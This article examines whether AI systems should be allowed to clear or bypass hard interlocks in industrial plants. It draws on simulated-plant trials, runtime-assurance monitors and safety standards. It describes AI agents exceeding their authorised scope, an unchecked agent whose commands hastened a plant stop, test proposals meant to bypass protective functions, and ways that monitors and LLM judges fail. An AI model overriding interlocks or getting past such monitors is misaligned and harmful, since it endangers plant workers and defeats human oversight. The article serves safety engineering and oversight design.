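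The NRC's draft US guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), calls for safety systems in which the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Developers can make a language model more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next word. But an engineer who knows the model's answer at 14.2 bar still cannot infer its answer at 14.3 bar.

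### A real trip that looks spurious

The formula gives only an average rate of wrong clearances, which can hide a dangerous pattern where the fault that raises the pressure also misleads the AI. Vyas and Mercangöz built a simulated reactor to test AI agents, and it has the parts needed to illustrate this pattern.

In the simulation, a controller keeps the reactor at 3.0 bar by venting hydrogen. An interlock trips at 4.00 bar, stops the heating and opens the vents fully, and it can be reset only below 3.80 bar. A second interlock trips at 4.35 bar and stops the plant. Both interlocks use the true pressure, while the controller uses a separate sensor that can develop a fault and read 1.2 bar low. The agents cannot bypass either interlock. Suppose, however, that an AI could bypass them and relied on the control system's data.

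| Moment | True pressure | Control sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 3.0 bar | 3.0 bar |
| The sensor starts to read low | 3.0 bar | 1.8 bar |
| The interlock trips | 4.00 bar | 2.8 bar |
| The pressure overshoots before the vents take effect | 4.2 bar | 3.0 bar |
| The logic will accept a reset | just below 3.80 bar | just below 2.6 bar |

When the sensor starts to read low, the controller closes the vent to bring the reading back up, and the true pressure rises until the interlock trips. When the true pressure is 4.2 bar, the AI receives a reading of 3.0 bar, which is exactly on target, so it classifies the trip as spurious and waives the interlock. Heating resumes, and the controller regains control of the vent and holds the reading at 3.0 bar, which keeps the true pressure at 4.2 bar. The reactor then runs above its trip limit and only 0.15 bar below the second interlock's trip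 point, while the control screen shows normal pressure.

The AI's diagnosis would be plausible, because an interlock transmitter that had failed and read 1.2 bar high at a true pressure of 3.0 bar would give the same two readings, 4.2 and 3.0. No person or program could tell the two cases apart from those numbers alone. In this example the plant's records might help, because they would show the control reading falling by 1.2 bar at once and the controller then closing the vent. If the control sensor had drifted slowly instead, the controller would have corrected for each small change, and the reading would have stayed near 3.0.

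Suppose one real overpressure in ten begins with a fault like this, and the AI clears all of those trips but makes no other mistakes. Its rate of wrong clearances is then 10%, so the protection does not even reach SIL 1. If the test scenarios left out this fault, it would still pass all 3,000 tests.

The AI therefore needs data that the control system's faults cannot corrupt. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a short 2022 paper from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, called for the data behind a safety-related AI to have the same integrity as the safety function. An ordinary control sensor does not meet that standard. A plant could install another safety-grade transmitter for the AI to use, but it could then connect that transmitter directly to the interlock's voting logic, without needing the AI.

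### The case for letting an AI clear trips

The arithmetic so far counts only the failures that the AI adds, but spurious trips also do damage. The vessel has about 0.5 spurious trips a year and 0.01 real ones. An AI that correctly cleared 90% of the spurious trips and wrongly cleared 2% of the real ones would avoid about 0.45 shutdowns a year, but would add 0.0002 unprotected overpressures a year, or one in 5,000 years. Only about one clearance in 2,250 would be wrong. If a wrong clearance does a thousand times as much harm as a needless shutdown, a trip should be cleared only when it is at least 99.9% certain to be spurious, and this AI's clearances exceed that threshold.

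The case for AI clearance rests on safety as well as money, because restarts are risky too. If more than one restart in 2,250 caused an accident as serious as an unprotected overpressure, the AI would prevent more accidents than it caused, even though the interlock's probability of failure on demand (PFD) would rise elevenfold.

People make mistakes too. If operators decided for themselves which trips to clear and wrongly cleared 10% of the real ones, in line with HSE's figure for alarm responses, an AI that wrongly cleared 2% would be a clear improvement. According to IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), AI may make more reliable and repeatable decisions where people are prone to error. It may also diagnose faults well. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation of 20 fault scenarios, plant stops fell from 18 to between 5 and 8 when agents based on three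 of the four language models handled the faults and another program or model checked their actions.

The restart argument is the hardest to answer because it weighs one danger to people against another. But it relies on the 2% figure for wrong clearances, which nobody has demonstrated. If the shared sensor fault raises that figure to 10%, about one clearance in 450 is wrong, and the AI no longer reaches 99.9%.

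Better sensors would also reduce the number of restarts without giving up any protection. By the earlier figures, two-out-of-three voting cuts both spurious trips and missed overpressures to about an eighth of the rate with one transmitter, even when common-cause failures are included. An AI that clears trips can reduce spurious shutdowns only by letting more real overpressures through. Extra transmitters won't help if the trips come from a limit set too close to normal operation. The remedy then is to redesign the process or the limit, with a proper review.

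A well-run plant does not let an operator override a trip on his own judgement. It requires a hazard review, a permit and compensating measures, so the AI's errors should be compared with those of the whole procedure. An AI could still improve that procedure by giving the reviewers a better diagnosis. The simulated agents reduced the number of stops without authority to bypass an interlock, which supports using AI to correct faults before they cause a trip.

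### Can the AI have a smaller role?

**Requesting a trip.** On the steam vessel, a wrong request from the AI stops production but does not directly endanger anyone. Requests still need a limit, because an AI that checked the vessel every minute and made one false request in 10,000 checks would cause about 53 needless trips a year, a hundred times as many as the transmitter. The plant could require the request to persist for several minutes, or have the AI lower the controller's pressure target before requesting a trip. The request should go through the manual shutdown so that the AI needs no connection to the safety logic. This approach does not suit equipment without a simple safe state, where a needless trip may be as dangerous as a missed one.

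In the reactor example, the AI could help most by pointing out that the two pressure readings disagree and asking a technician to read a third gauge. It could also retrieve records of calibration and earlier trips. To do this, it has to read data from the interlock, and on some plants a program that can read that data may also be able to change the interlock.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes plants where the control and safety systems share one engineering workstation, normally with access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety system. An AI agent working from such a workstation may need only a password to change the trip logic, even if it has been instructed only to read.

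**Recommending a reset** is safe while the logic checks the pressure itself, but the AI can still misjudge the cause of the trip. In the simulated reactor, the open vents bring the true pressure below 3.80 bar, and the logic accepts a reset. The control sensor now reads below 2.6, so the controller closes the vent again, and the pressure climbs back to 4.00. An AI that kept requesting resets could repeat this cycle all day, with the logic permitting each one. IET warns more generally that an AI may increase the number of demands on a safety system. A fixed rule could stop the cycle by refusing resets after a second trip within an hour until a technician has tested both sensors.

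The plant could go further and require the AI's agreement before a person resets the interlock. The plant would lose production if the AI wrongly refused, but the usual checks could still catch a wrong agreement, provided that people did not become less careful because the AI had agreed. Managers would need a way to overrule a refusal, because otherwise the AI could block every restart.

An advisory AI could clear low-consequence faults if fixed logic checks each request. IET accepts that an occasional wrong decision may be tolerable where the consequences are low, for instance on a machine behind guards. For example, a robot in a fenced cell might stop whenever its gripper drops a box. An AI with a camera could detect that the box has fallen clear and send a restart request. Fixed logic would grant it only if the gate is locked, the light curtain is clear, the motor current is normal and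 the AI has made fewer than three such requests in the shift. The AI has no access to the gate interlock, so a wrong request may break some boxes but cannot put anyone in the robot's path.

This arrangement works because the fixed checks are enough to keep people safe without the AI. If they were not, safety would depend on the AI's answer, and the AI would again have to be as reliable as a protective component. Engineers, not the AI, should therefore decide in advance which faults qualify.

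Some frontier AI models did not reliably stay within their authorised scope in 2026, so the plant has to enforce these limits outside the model. Telling the AI not to touch the interlock is not enough, and neither is a list of permitted commands that the AI's own software can edit. NRC guidance similarly calls for a disconnected cable or a hardwired key switch to keep a workstation that can change a reactor's safety settings from changing more than one division of the safety system at a time. It does not accept a disconnection made by software. On the steam vessel, the interlock could send its readings to the AI over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, and the only wire from the AI's computer to the shutdown valve could be one that can close the valve but not open it.

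## What have trials of AI advisers above interlocks shown?

In simulation, AI agents have prevented many plant shutdowns while having no control over the interlocks. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, a simulated operator made the routine reset requests, so this is not evidence that an AI can judge when to lift a trip. Work closer to real equipment is at an earlier stage, and the designs start with an adviser that can only read data.

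### Limiting a controller that nobody can verify

Runtime assurance uses a simple, verified monitor outside the AI that can take control from it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits to Seto and colleagues and to Sha. An advanced controller, which may be an AI, normally runs the equipment. The monitor checks the equipment's state in every control cycle and switches to a simple backup controller when necessary.

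Control has to switch to the backup controller before the equipment reaches its limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the equipment safe from then on. A common switching rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the equipment can move in one cycle, and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

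Suppose an AI moves the steam valve on the pressure vessel, and the designer wants to keep the pressure below 13 bar to leave a margin before the interlock at 14. The backup controller closes the steam valve, which takes 30 seconds. Steam can raise the pressure by 1 bar per minute, so the pressure may rise another 0.5 bar while the valve closes. The backup must therefore take over before the pressure reaches 12.5 bar. If the monitor checks every six seconds, the pressure can rise 0.1 bar between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 12.4 bar.

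The design is attractive because this guarantee holds whatever the AI does. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the AI, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, they don't have to repeat this work when the AI changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority", since the AI proposes what to do but its power to act depends on the monitor.

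The guarantee fails if the monitor's pressure transmitter is wrong. If it reads 1.2 bar low, the monitor does not switch until the true pressure is at least 13.6 bar, and the pressure can peak at 14.2 bar if nothing else acts. The interlock then has to close the shutdown valve, which it can do only if it has its own transmitter.

Random errors are easier to handle than a biased sensor. If the monitor misses one dangerous reading in a hundred at random, the designer can lower the switching point by 0.2 bar to allow for two more checks, which makes the chance of missing all three one in a million. A transmitter that reads low makes the monitor miss every time, so repeated checks don't help. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which concerns radio networks, makes this point about an attacker who corrupts the measurements. The paper reports no known earlier guarantee that covers errors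 other than zero or random ones.

The guarantee also depends on the model and the computer. If steam can raise the pressure by 2 bar per minute, intervening at 12.4 bar is too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace prior verification of the backup controller. They use this to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s whose neural networks occasionally give unsafe commands. This allows a wider choice of backup controllers but makes safety depend even more on the checks.

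The designer must also decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched design, which returns control as soon as the boundary condition clears, from a latched one, which waits for a separate release condition. On the vessel, an unlatched monitor would return the valve to the AI just below 12.4 bar, and a faulty AI would drive the pressure back up. A latched design can wait until a person has assessed the problem, much like an interlock that needs a manual reset. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system stays latched only until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

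### A simulated plant with eleven interlocks

The plant in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the acetone in a distillation column. It has eight automatic controllers, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. Once tripped, each interlock stays on until the measured quantity has passed a reset threshold and someone requests a reset. Six of them also stop the whole plant, which ends the run.

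Every command passes through the same order of authority. An automatic controller first calculates a valve position, and the AI agent may then alter the request, for example by changing the controller's target. Any active interlock overrides the result. Physical faults come last and determine what the equipment does. If a fault has reduced the hydrogen vent to 20% of its capacity, the gas escapes slowly even when an interlock orders the vent fully open. Placing the interlock above the AI therefore prevents the AI from overriding the interlock's command, but doesn't ensure that the valve can carry it out.

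An agent may change a controller's target within a fixed range, change the feed rate, start a spare pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It cannot change a trip limit. Once the reset condition is met, it may also request a reset of an interlock that does not stop the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz report no results on how well agents judged these requests.

The 20 scenarios use ten types of fault, alone or in combinations of two or three. If nobody intervenes, losing the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column stops the plant in about seven minutes, while a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar low stops it in about three hours. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

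The researchers tested four language models and five ways of checking their proposals:

- **Format only:** the software accepts any command that the interface allows.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
- **Digital twin:** a simulation predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Fixed rules:** software checks the evidence, the hazard, the agent's authority and the required procedure.
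- **Fixed rules with prediction:** the proposal must pass the rules and a 30-minute simulation.

An agent had up to four attempts at each decision. If they all failed, the digital twin could still send the best imperfect proposal, provided it improved on doing nothing. Otherwise, the plant received no new command. In the main runs, an agent made one decision when a fault appeared and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

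| Stops in 20 scenarios | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules with prediction | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For every model except Llama 3.2 3B, the agents accounted for nearly all the improvement. Stops fell from 18 to 7 with the agents but no check on whether a command was wise. Adding the checks changed the number only slightly, to between 5 and 8.

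Checking may have added so little because the scenarios were difficult. Most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios. Four involved a loss of condenser cooling, and three involved a leak from the drum that collects liquid at the top of the column. A separate search found no single permitted command that could keep the plant within limits in the four cooling scenarios. The better models had probably already succeeded in most of the easy scenarios.

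Llama's stops fell from 13 to 7 with the fixed rules, but probably not because the rules blocked harmful commands. In the four scenarios with one failed pump, the agent did nothing when unchecked but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes under the fixed rules. The rules require an agent to record its evidence and the hazard it is addressing, which may have guided a weak model towards a usable command. The experiment did not separate that effect from the effect of rejecting proposals.

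Checks seem to matter more when an agent can act often. In another set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault persisted. The plant stopped nine times when nothing checked the agent's decisions, but five times when the digital twin or the fixed rules did. In one run, the unchecked agent responded to a leaking drum by lowering the target for its liquid level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. The agent had no control over the interlock, which still stopped the plant when the level became too low.

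### Why a language-model judge may fail

The language-model judge raised the number of plant stops from 13 to 15 with Llama and, in the runs with repeated decisions, from 9 to 11 with GPT-5 nano. One reason is that the judge reviewed a description of the plant without calculating what the commands would do. In one scenario with a restricted vent, it let the agent repeatedly cut the feed and change the pressure target. These commands upset the balance between the reactor and the column until the drum ran low and stopped the plant, after the original fault had gone.

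The agent and the judge were also the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. In an invented example, 20% of an agent's proposals are harmful. If the judge errs independently and misses one harmful proposal in five, the harmful proposals it approves make up 4% of all proposals. If it shares the agent's mistakes and misses four in five, they make up 16%. If it also rejects a quarter of the good proposals, the plant loses useful help in another 20% of cases. In total, 36% of decisions are then wrong, compared with 20% without the judge.

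In this simulation, a wrongful rejection mostly means lost production, because an uncorrected fault normally ends in a protective stop. If a judge decided whether to lift trips, its wrongful approvals would do the most damage, and two copies of the same model are likely to share those errors. The evidence against judges is limited. The judge made no difference to the number of stops for Qwen and Mistral, and GPT-5 nano did slightly better with it in the main runs. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each configuration only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

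### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation pauses while the model produces a decision. With the digital twin as the check, Mistral 7B took an average of 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' computer. That is almost seven minutes, about as long as the plant can run after losing the pump that returns liquid to the column. On a real plant, the command to start the spare pump could arrive just as the interlock stopped production. Agents can be much faster, since GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds without a check and 28 with the fixed rules, but the delay makes the slower checks less useful for faults that develop quickly.

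Besides matching the simulated plant exactly, the digital twin started each prediction from the plant's true state, which would not be possible with a real plant. In the scenario with the biased pressure sensor, the twin therefore began with the correct pressure, although finding that pressure is the hardest part of the problem. A twin of a real plant would have to estimate it from the plant's instruments, including the faulty one. The fixed rules need no such model, so their results are easier to transfer to a real plant, provided engineers write suitable rules for it.

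Every five minutes after the last fault in a scenario ended, the simulated operator requested a reset of every latched interlock, and the logic granted the request if the reset condition held. The simulation used the scenario's timetable to determine when the faults had ended. A real operator has to work out whether they have ended, so the simulation leaves out the judgement an AI would need to advise on resets.

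The diagnosis results are the closest evidence on that judgement. When the monitoring software first confirmed a fault, the researchers asked several diagnosers to rank the possible causes. In 14 of 20 scenarios, a simple rule-based program gave the top rank to a fault that was really present. GPT-5 nano did so in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. In most mistakes, the diagnoser confused faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor. An AI that blamed the sensor when the vent was restricted might call a real overpressure spurious.

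Two mistakes in 20 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%, so the test is too small to show that an AI could stay within the limit given earlier of one wrongly cleared trip in 125. But all three diagnosers included a true fault among their top three candidates in every scenario, which is a good result for an adviser whose list a technician checks.

### Judging the action instead of the diagnosis

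A correct diagnosis can still lead to a bad action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test for this, and the fixed rules in the simulated plant come from the same framework. An AI system must submit its proposed action with its diagnosis, evidence, confidence and recovery plan. Software then compares this record with a plant profile written by engineers.

The profile gives the system one of three levels of authority. At the advisory level, it may explain, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but not issue plant commands. At the supervised level, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At the constrained autonomous level, it may propose actions from a fixed list within set operating limits. Authority may narrow during an event, for example because a sensor has become unreliable, but it may not widen on the basis of the AI's own assessment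 that the situation demands it. This rule is important for interlocks because the AI's calculations may most favour lifting a trip when its data are wrong.

Each record then has to pass five gates:

| Gate | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Record | The record is complete and valid |
| Evidence | The data are available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
| Hazard | The system has understood the danger well enough to justify the action |
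| Admissibility | Its authority and the plant's procedures allow the action |
| Consequence | The predicted effects stay within limits over a period that the system cannot shorten |

A record that fails any gate receives no score and is not ranked, so good marks elsewhere cannot compensate for a dangerous fault. *ADMITBench* gives admissibility a weight of 0.2 in the final score of an acceptable record. Without the gates, a weighted average would still give 0.8 to an action that was perfect except for exceeding its authority, and that action could rank above a more modest one that broke no rule.

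"Verify", "hold" and "escalate" are valid answers when the evidence is weak or the AI lacks authority. In one case, set in a distillation column, the system must escalate because it lacks the authority to act. Suppose the vessel has tripped at 14 bar and an advisory system flags the transmitter as possibly faulty. A recommendation to read the separate gauge could pass, but a command to reopen the steam valve would fail even if the transmitter later proved faulty. Waiting can also fail, because the consequence gate can include a check for dangerous delay.

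*ADMITBench* reports no results for any AI model. Misra and colleagues list such evaluations as future work and have written profiles for only two types of equipment. The gates also depend on the profile being accurate. If an engineer forgot that the gauge and the transmitter share a pipe, the software could count their matching readings as two independent pieces of evidence.

In the simulated plant, the fixed rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals from a test program, including four attempts to bypass a protective function. The rules are therefore a useful filter, but most of the protection still has to come from the physical separation between the agent and the interlock.

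### Moving towards real equipment

AI advisers can also warn operators earlier without access to the protection system. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin designed one for ships that take on hydrogen fuel (*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, 2026). It estimates how fast hydrogen is leaking and predicts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the emergency shutdown. The shutdown uses separate, conventional logic and triggers when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the concentration at which it can ignite, whatever the AI predicts.

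Flehmig and colleagues tested the system on recorded hydrogen releases in a channel, not during refuelling. Its average error in concentration was about 0.018. If that figure is a fraction by volume, the error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half the minimum concentration at which hydrogen can ignite. An operator could use a forecast of that quality to decide where to look, and its confidence bounds indicate how reliable it is, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a shutdown.

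*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed language-model assistant for part of the ALICE experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The assistant would at first only advise operators, and would later gain limited power to act. The equipment it would help run supplies the timing and trigger signals that ALICE needs to record physics data. When some channels give poor data, an operator has to work out, often under time pressure, whether the cause is a brief communication error, a wrong setting or a hardware fault.

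In the planned pilot, the assistant can read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents but cannot send commands. It runs on an isolated network without an internet connection. It shows the operator which documents and versions an answer came from, so the operator can notice an outdated procedure.

A later stage would add "Quick Commands", such as resetting a group of electronics boards under known safe conditions. Experts would approve each command and its limits in advance. The assistant would propose a command, explain why, and show the exact low-level operations it would trigger. An authorised operator would have to confirm the command. Separate software would then check the state of the equipment and block the command if, for example, the particle beam was in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicted with the command.

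These commands would reset electronics rather than lift a hard interlock, so the plan suits faults with limited consequences. The fixed checks matter more than the confirmation, because an operator who has seen many good proposals may approve the next one without reading it. The preview of low-level operations helps only if the operator understands them and has time to check them.

Mermer and colleagues report no results from the pilot. They plan to have operators mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and complete questionnaires on workload and trust. They also plan to measure how quickly operators diagnose faults with and without the assistant. These measures could miss the most important error, which is wrongly accepting a proposed reset, because the operator may also mark that reset as correct. A trial of the Quick Commands would therefore need someone to review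 the confirmed resets afterwards, using the equipment's own records.

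## What do standards, regulators and laws require?

None of the main standards, guidance documents or laws expressly forbids or permits an AI to clear a hard interlock. They address the question indirectly, by setting out the evidence required before a component may be used in a safety function. Laws bind the maker or operator, standards usually bind them only through a contract, a regulator or a law that refers to the standard, and guidance is not binding.

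### The AI entry in IEC 61508

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, includes a table of techniques for designing the structure of safety software, including AI for fault correction. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that the table marks this technique "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. At SIL 1, the table gives no recommendation for or against it, according to *AI at work* (2021). A designer may still use a technique marked "not recommended" after justifying it and agreeing it with the safety assessor.

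Engineers disagree about how much the entry covers. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, treats it as advice against using any AI above SIL 1. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, think it does not apply to an AI that performs the system's normal function. The next entry in the table is dynamic reconfiguration, and they take both entries to concern how a control system reacts to its own faults.

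The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it still covers an AI that clears spurious trips. When such an AI determines that the steam vessel's transmitter has failed high and makes the logic ignore it, the AI is correcting a supposed fault in the safety system. Using this AI on a SIL 2 interlock is therefore "not recommended" on either reading. A trained program that continuously estimates the pressure would be harder to classify.

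Another part of the standard is more favorable to AI. Braband and Schäbe quote it as stating that AI may support fault correction and supervisory actions "in a very efficient way". The stated reason is that engineers can derive the rules from the specification and check them against it. This reasoning fits an expert system better than a neural network, which has no written rules to check.

The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has a broader entry, for AI and machine learning in general. A draft amendment of April 2026, published in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would clarify that the entry concerns software that runs in the finished system, not the tools developers use to write it. The entry would therefore cover an AI that released a train's brakes, but not one that helped write the braking software. The amendment adds no new technical requirements, partly because the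 drafters found no mature standards for verifying AI in such systems.

### When does an adviser need a safety integrity level?

Braband and Schäbe think an assistance system normally needs no safety integrity level (SIL) if a person can always override it. But IEC 61508 can also apply to decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022). The two positions are compatible if being able to override the AI requires having other evidence, such as a separate pressure gauge, that shows whether its diagnosis is right.

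For an AI that does need a SIL, Braband and Schäbe propose treating its mistakes as random failures and giving them a share of the failures that the SIL allows. Their example is a program that sorts objects into two groups by a single number, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group. On the vessel, the number could be a score for how genuine a trip looks. Suppose spurious trips score 0 on average and real trips score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI clears every trip that scores below a cut-off *z*. The share of real trips that it wrongly clears is then

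*w* = Φ(*z* − 4),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a cut-off of 1.59, the AI wrongly clears 0.8% of real trips, which uses up the rest of the vessel's SIL 2 allowance. It also leaves about 6% of spurious trips uncleared, which seems a small price.

The weak point is the average score of 4 for real trips. If engineers estimated it from ten real trips, there is about a 6% chance that the estimate is at least 0.5 too high. In that case the AI wrongly clears at least 2.8% of real trips, and the interlock no longer meets SIL 2. The scores also might not follow a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe therefore want developers to disclose the model to the assessor, who has to check that the model is correct and that the training data are representative.

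Operating experience is a poor substitute for that check. Braband and Schäbe cite a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Three million hours is about 340 years, and the vessel would have only three or four real trips in that time.

### Six ways to use AI near a safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) offers a better way to classify an adviser. It is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. One of its classification schemes has six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column illustrate them for the steam vessel.

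| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions about its function | The AI can clear a trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make such decisions | The AI diagnoses transmitter faults inside the safety controller |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | The AI drafts the trip logic |
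| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | The AI helps develop a display of sensor faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The AI changes the controller's target, and so how often the interlock must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | The AI forecasts the plant's steam bill on an isolated computer |

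An AI that can clear a trip is at level A1, even if its supplier sells it as an adviser. The level depends on whether the AI can make automated decisions, not on how often it makes them.

An adviser that can only display a diagnosis normally belongs at C. A one-way data link does not by itself move it to D, because the adviser can still influence the interlock through the operator who reads the screen and presses the reset button. ISO/IEC reserve C for AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the operator cannot judge a reset without the adviser, the adviser does not meet that condition, and engineers should assess it as part of the safety system, at A2.

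The report combines the usage level with a technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology fully under existing safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that make up for the gaps. For Class III, nobody has identified enough such methods. A short decision tree that an engineer can read could be Class I. A large language model that clears trips would probably be Class III at level A1, which is the hardest combination to justify.

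The report leaves the final judgement to other standards. ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. In an industry with such a ban, AI is not allowed in the safety system and therefore must not clear an interlock.

### What the next editions may change

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to turn the report's ideas into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it together with the existing safety standards. Progress has been slow. ISO and IEC dropped an earlier single-document version in May 2024, and Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee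 draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

National committees voted in May 2025 on a draft of the software part of IEC 61508's third edition, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* lists its final text as registered for approval on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

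The new edition should replace the argument over one table entry with a clearer division. A draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, covers Class I software directly and Class II software only if it also meets the extra requirements of TS 22440. It does not list Class III. If the final text keeps that wording, a company could claim compliance for a Class II program that clears trips, as long as the program met both documents. Trained models would then have their first clear way to comply with the general standard, though not necessarily an easy one. That option would not be open to a language model in Class III.

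### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment, such as the vessel's controller. According to the guidance, the models are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. Nine agencies in seven countries issued it jointly, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart.

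Clearing a trip is plainly a safety decision, so this passage nearly answers the question for language models. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies do not define a safety decision, so a recommendation to clear a trip may or may not count as one. The passage is less direct about other kinds of machine learning. The agencies' table of established and potential uses includes small predictive models inside local controllers that help keep equipment in a known safe state.

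The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They warn that when an AI acts directly on a process, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. For an AI that already changes control logic, they suggest thresholds or separate sensors that prompt a person to step in. On the steam vessel, a plant could let the AI adjust the controller's target between 9 and 10 bar but require an operator's approval for anything higher. CISA leaves each plant to decide how much time and information that operator needs.

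In the third relevant passage, the agencies say they want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails, with thresholds for doing so set in advance. If the AI that sets the vessel's target starts to drift, an ordinary controller can take over at 10 bar. The advice makes less sense for an AI that holds a trip open, because an operator would suddenly have to judge a possible overpressure that the AI had been managing. The safer fallback there is to let the interlock close the valve.

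CISA recommends that operators test an AI by comparing its false alarms with how often the real condition occurs. This is particularly useful for trip diagnosis because it would expose a program that labeled every trip spurious.

### Britain's nuclear regulator and AI monitors

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to report on how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations. The report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), gives Adelard's views and does not bind plant operators. Adelard recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people who supervise it, before looking at the AI component.

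Adelard holds that monitors must limit AI systems if those systems are to be both effective and safe. These two aims conflict. If a monitor took over from the AI whenever the steam vessel exceeded 10.1 bar, it would be very safe, but the AI would hardly ever control anything. Raising the threshold to 13.9 bar would leave the AI free to operate but give the interlock almost no margin. If the AI could clear the monitor's intervention, that would defeat the monitor's purpose.

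Adelard also assumes that developers train a model before deployment and then leave it unchanged. If the model kept learning, developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Even a fixed model may need people who can recognise when it is failing. This is demanding for a control-room operator, and Adelard lists the design of human-AI interaction among the unsolved challenges.

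### Who holds authority at each aviation level

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it leaves to the user. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides three levels into six sublevels in total.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Full |
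| 2A | Carries out decisions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

If an AI had been monitoring the A320's landing gear at Warsaw, a message that the left leg was not yet compressed would have been Level 1A. Releasing the ground spoilers by itself, with the pilots able to stop it, would have been Level 2B. The level alone does not determine whether the release would be acceptable. A pilot with full authority over an AI may still be unable to override a hard interlock, as the Warsaw crew were unable to override the lock-out. An AI at Level 2A could therefore carry out only commands that the pilot could already give.

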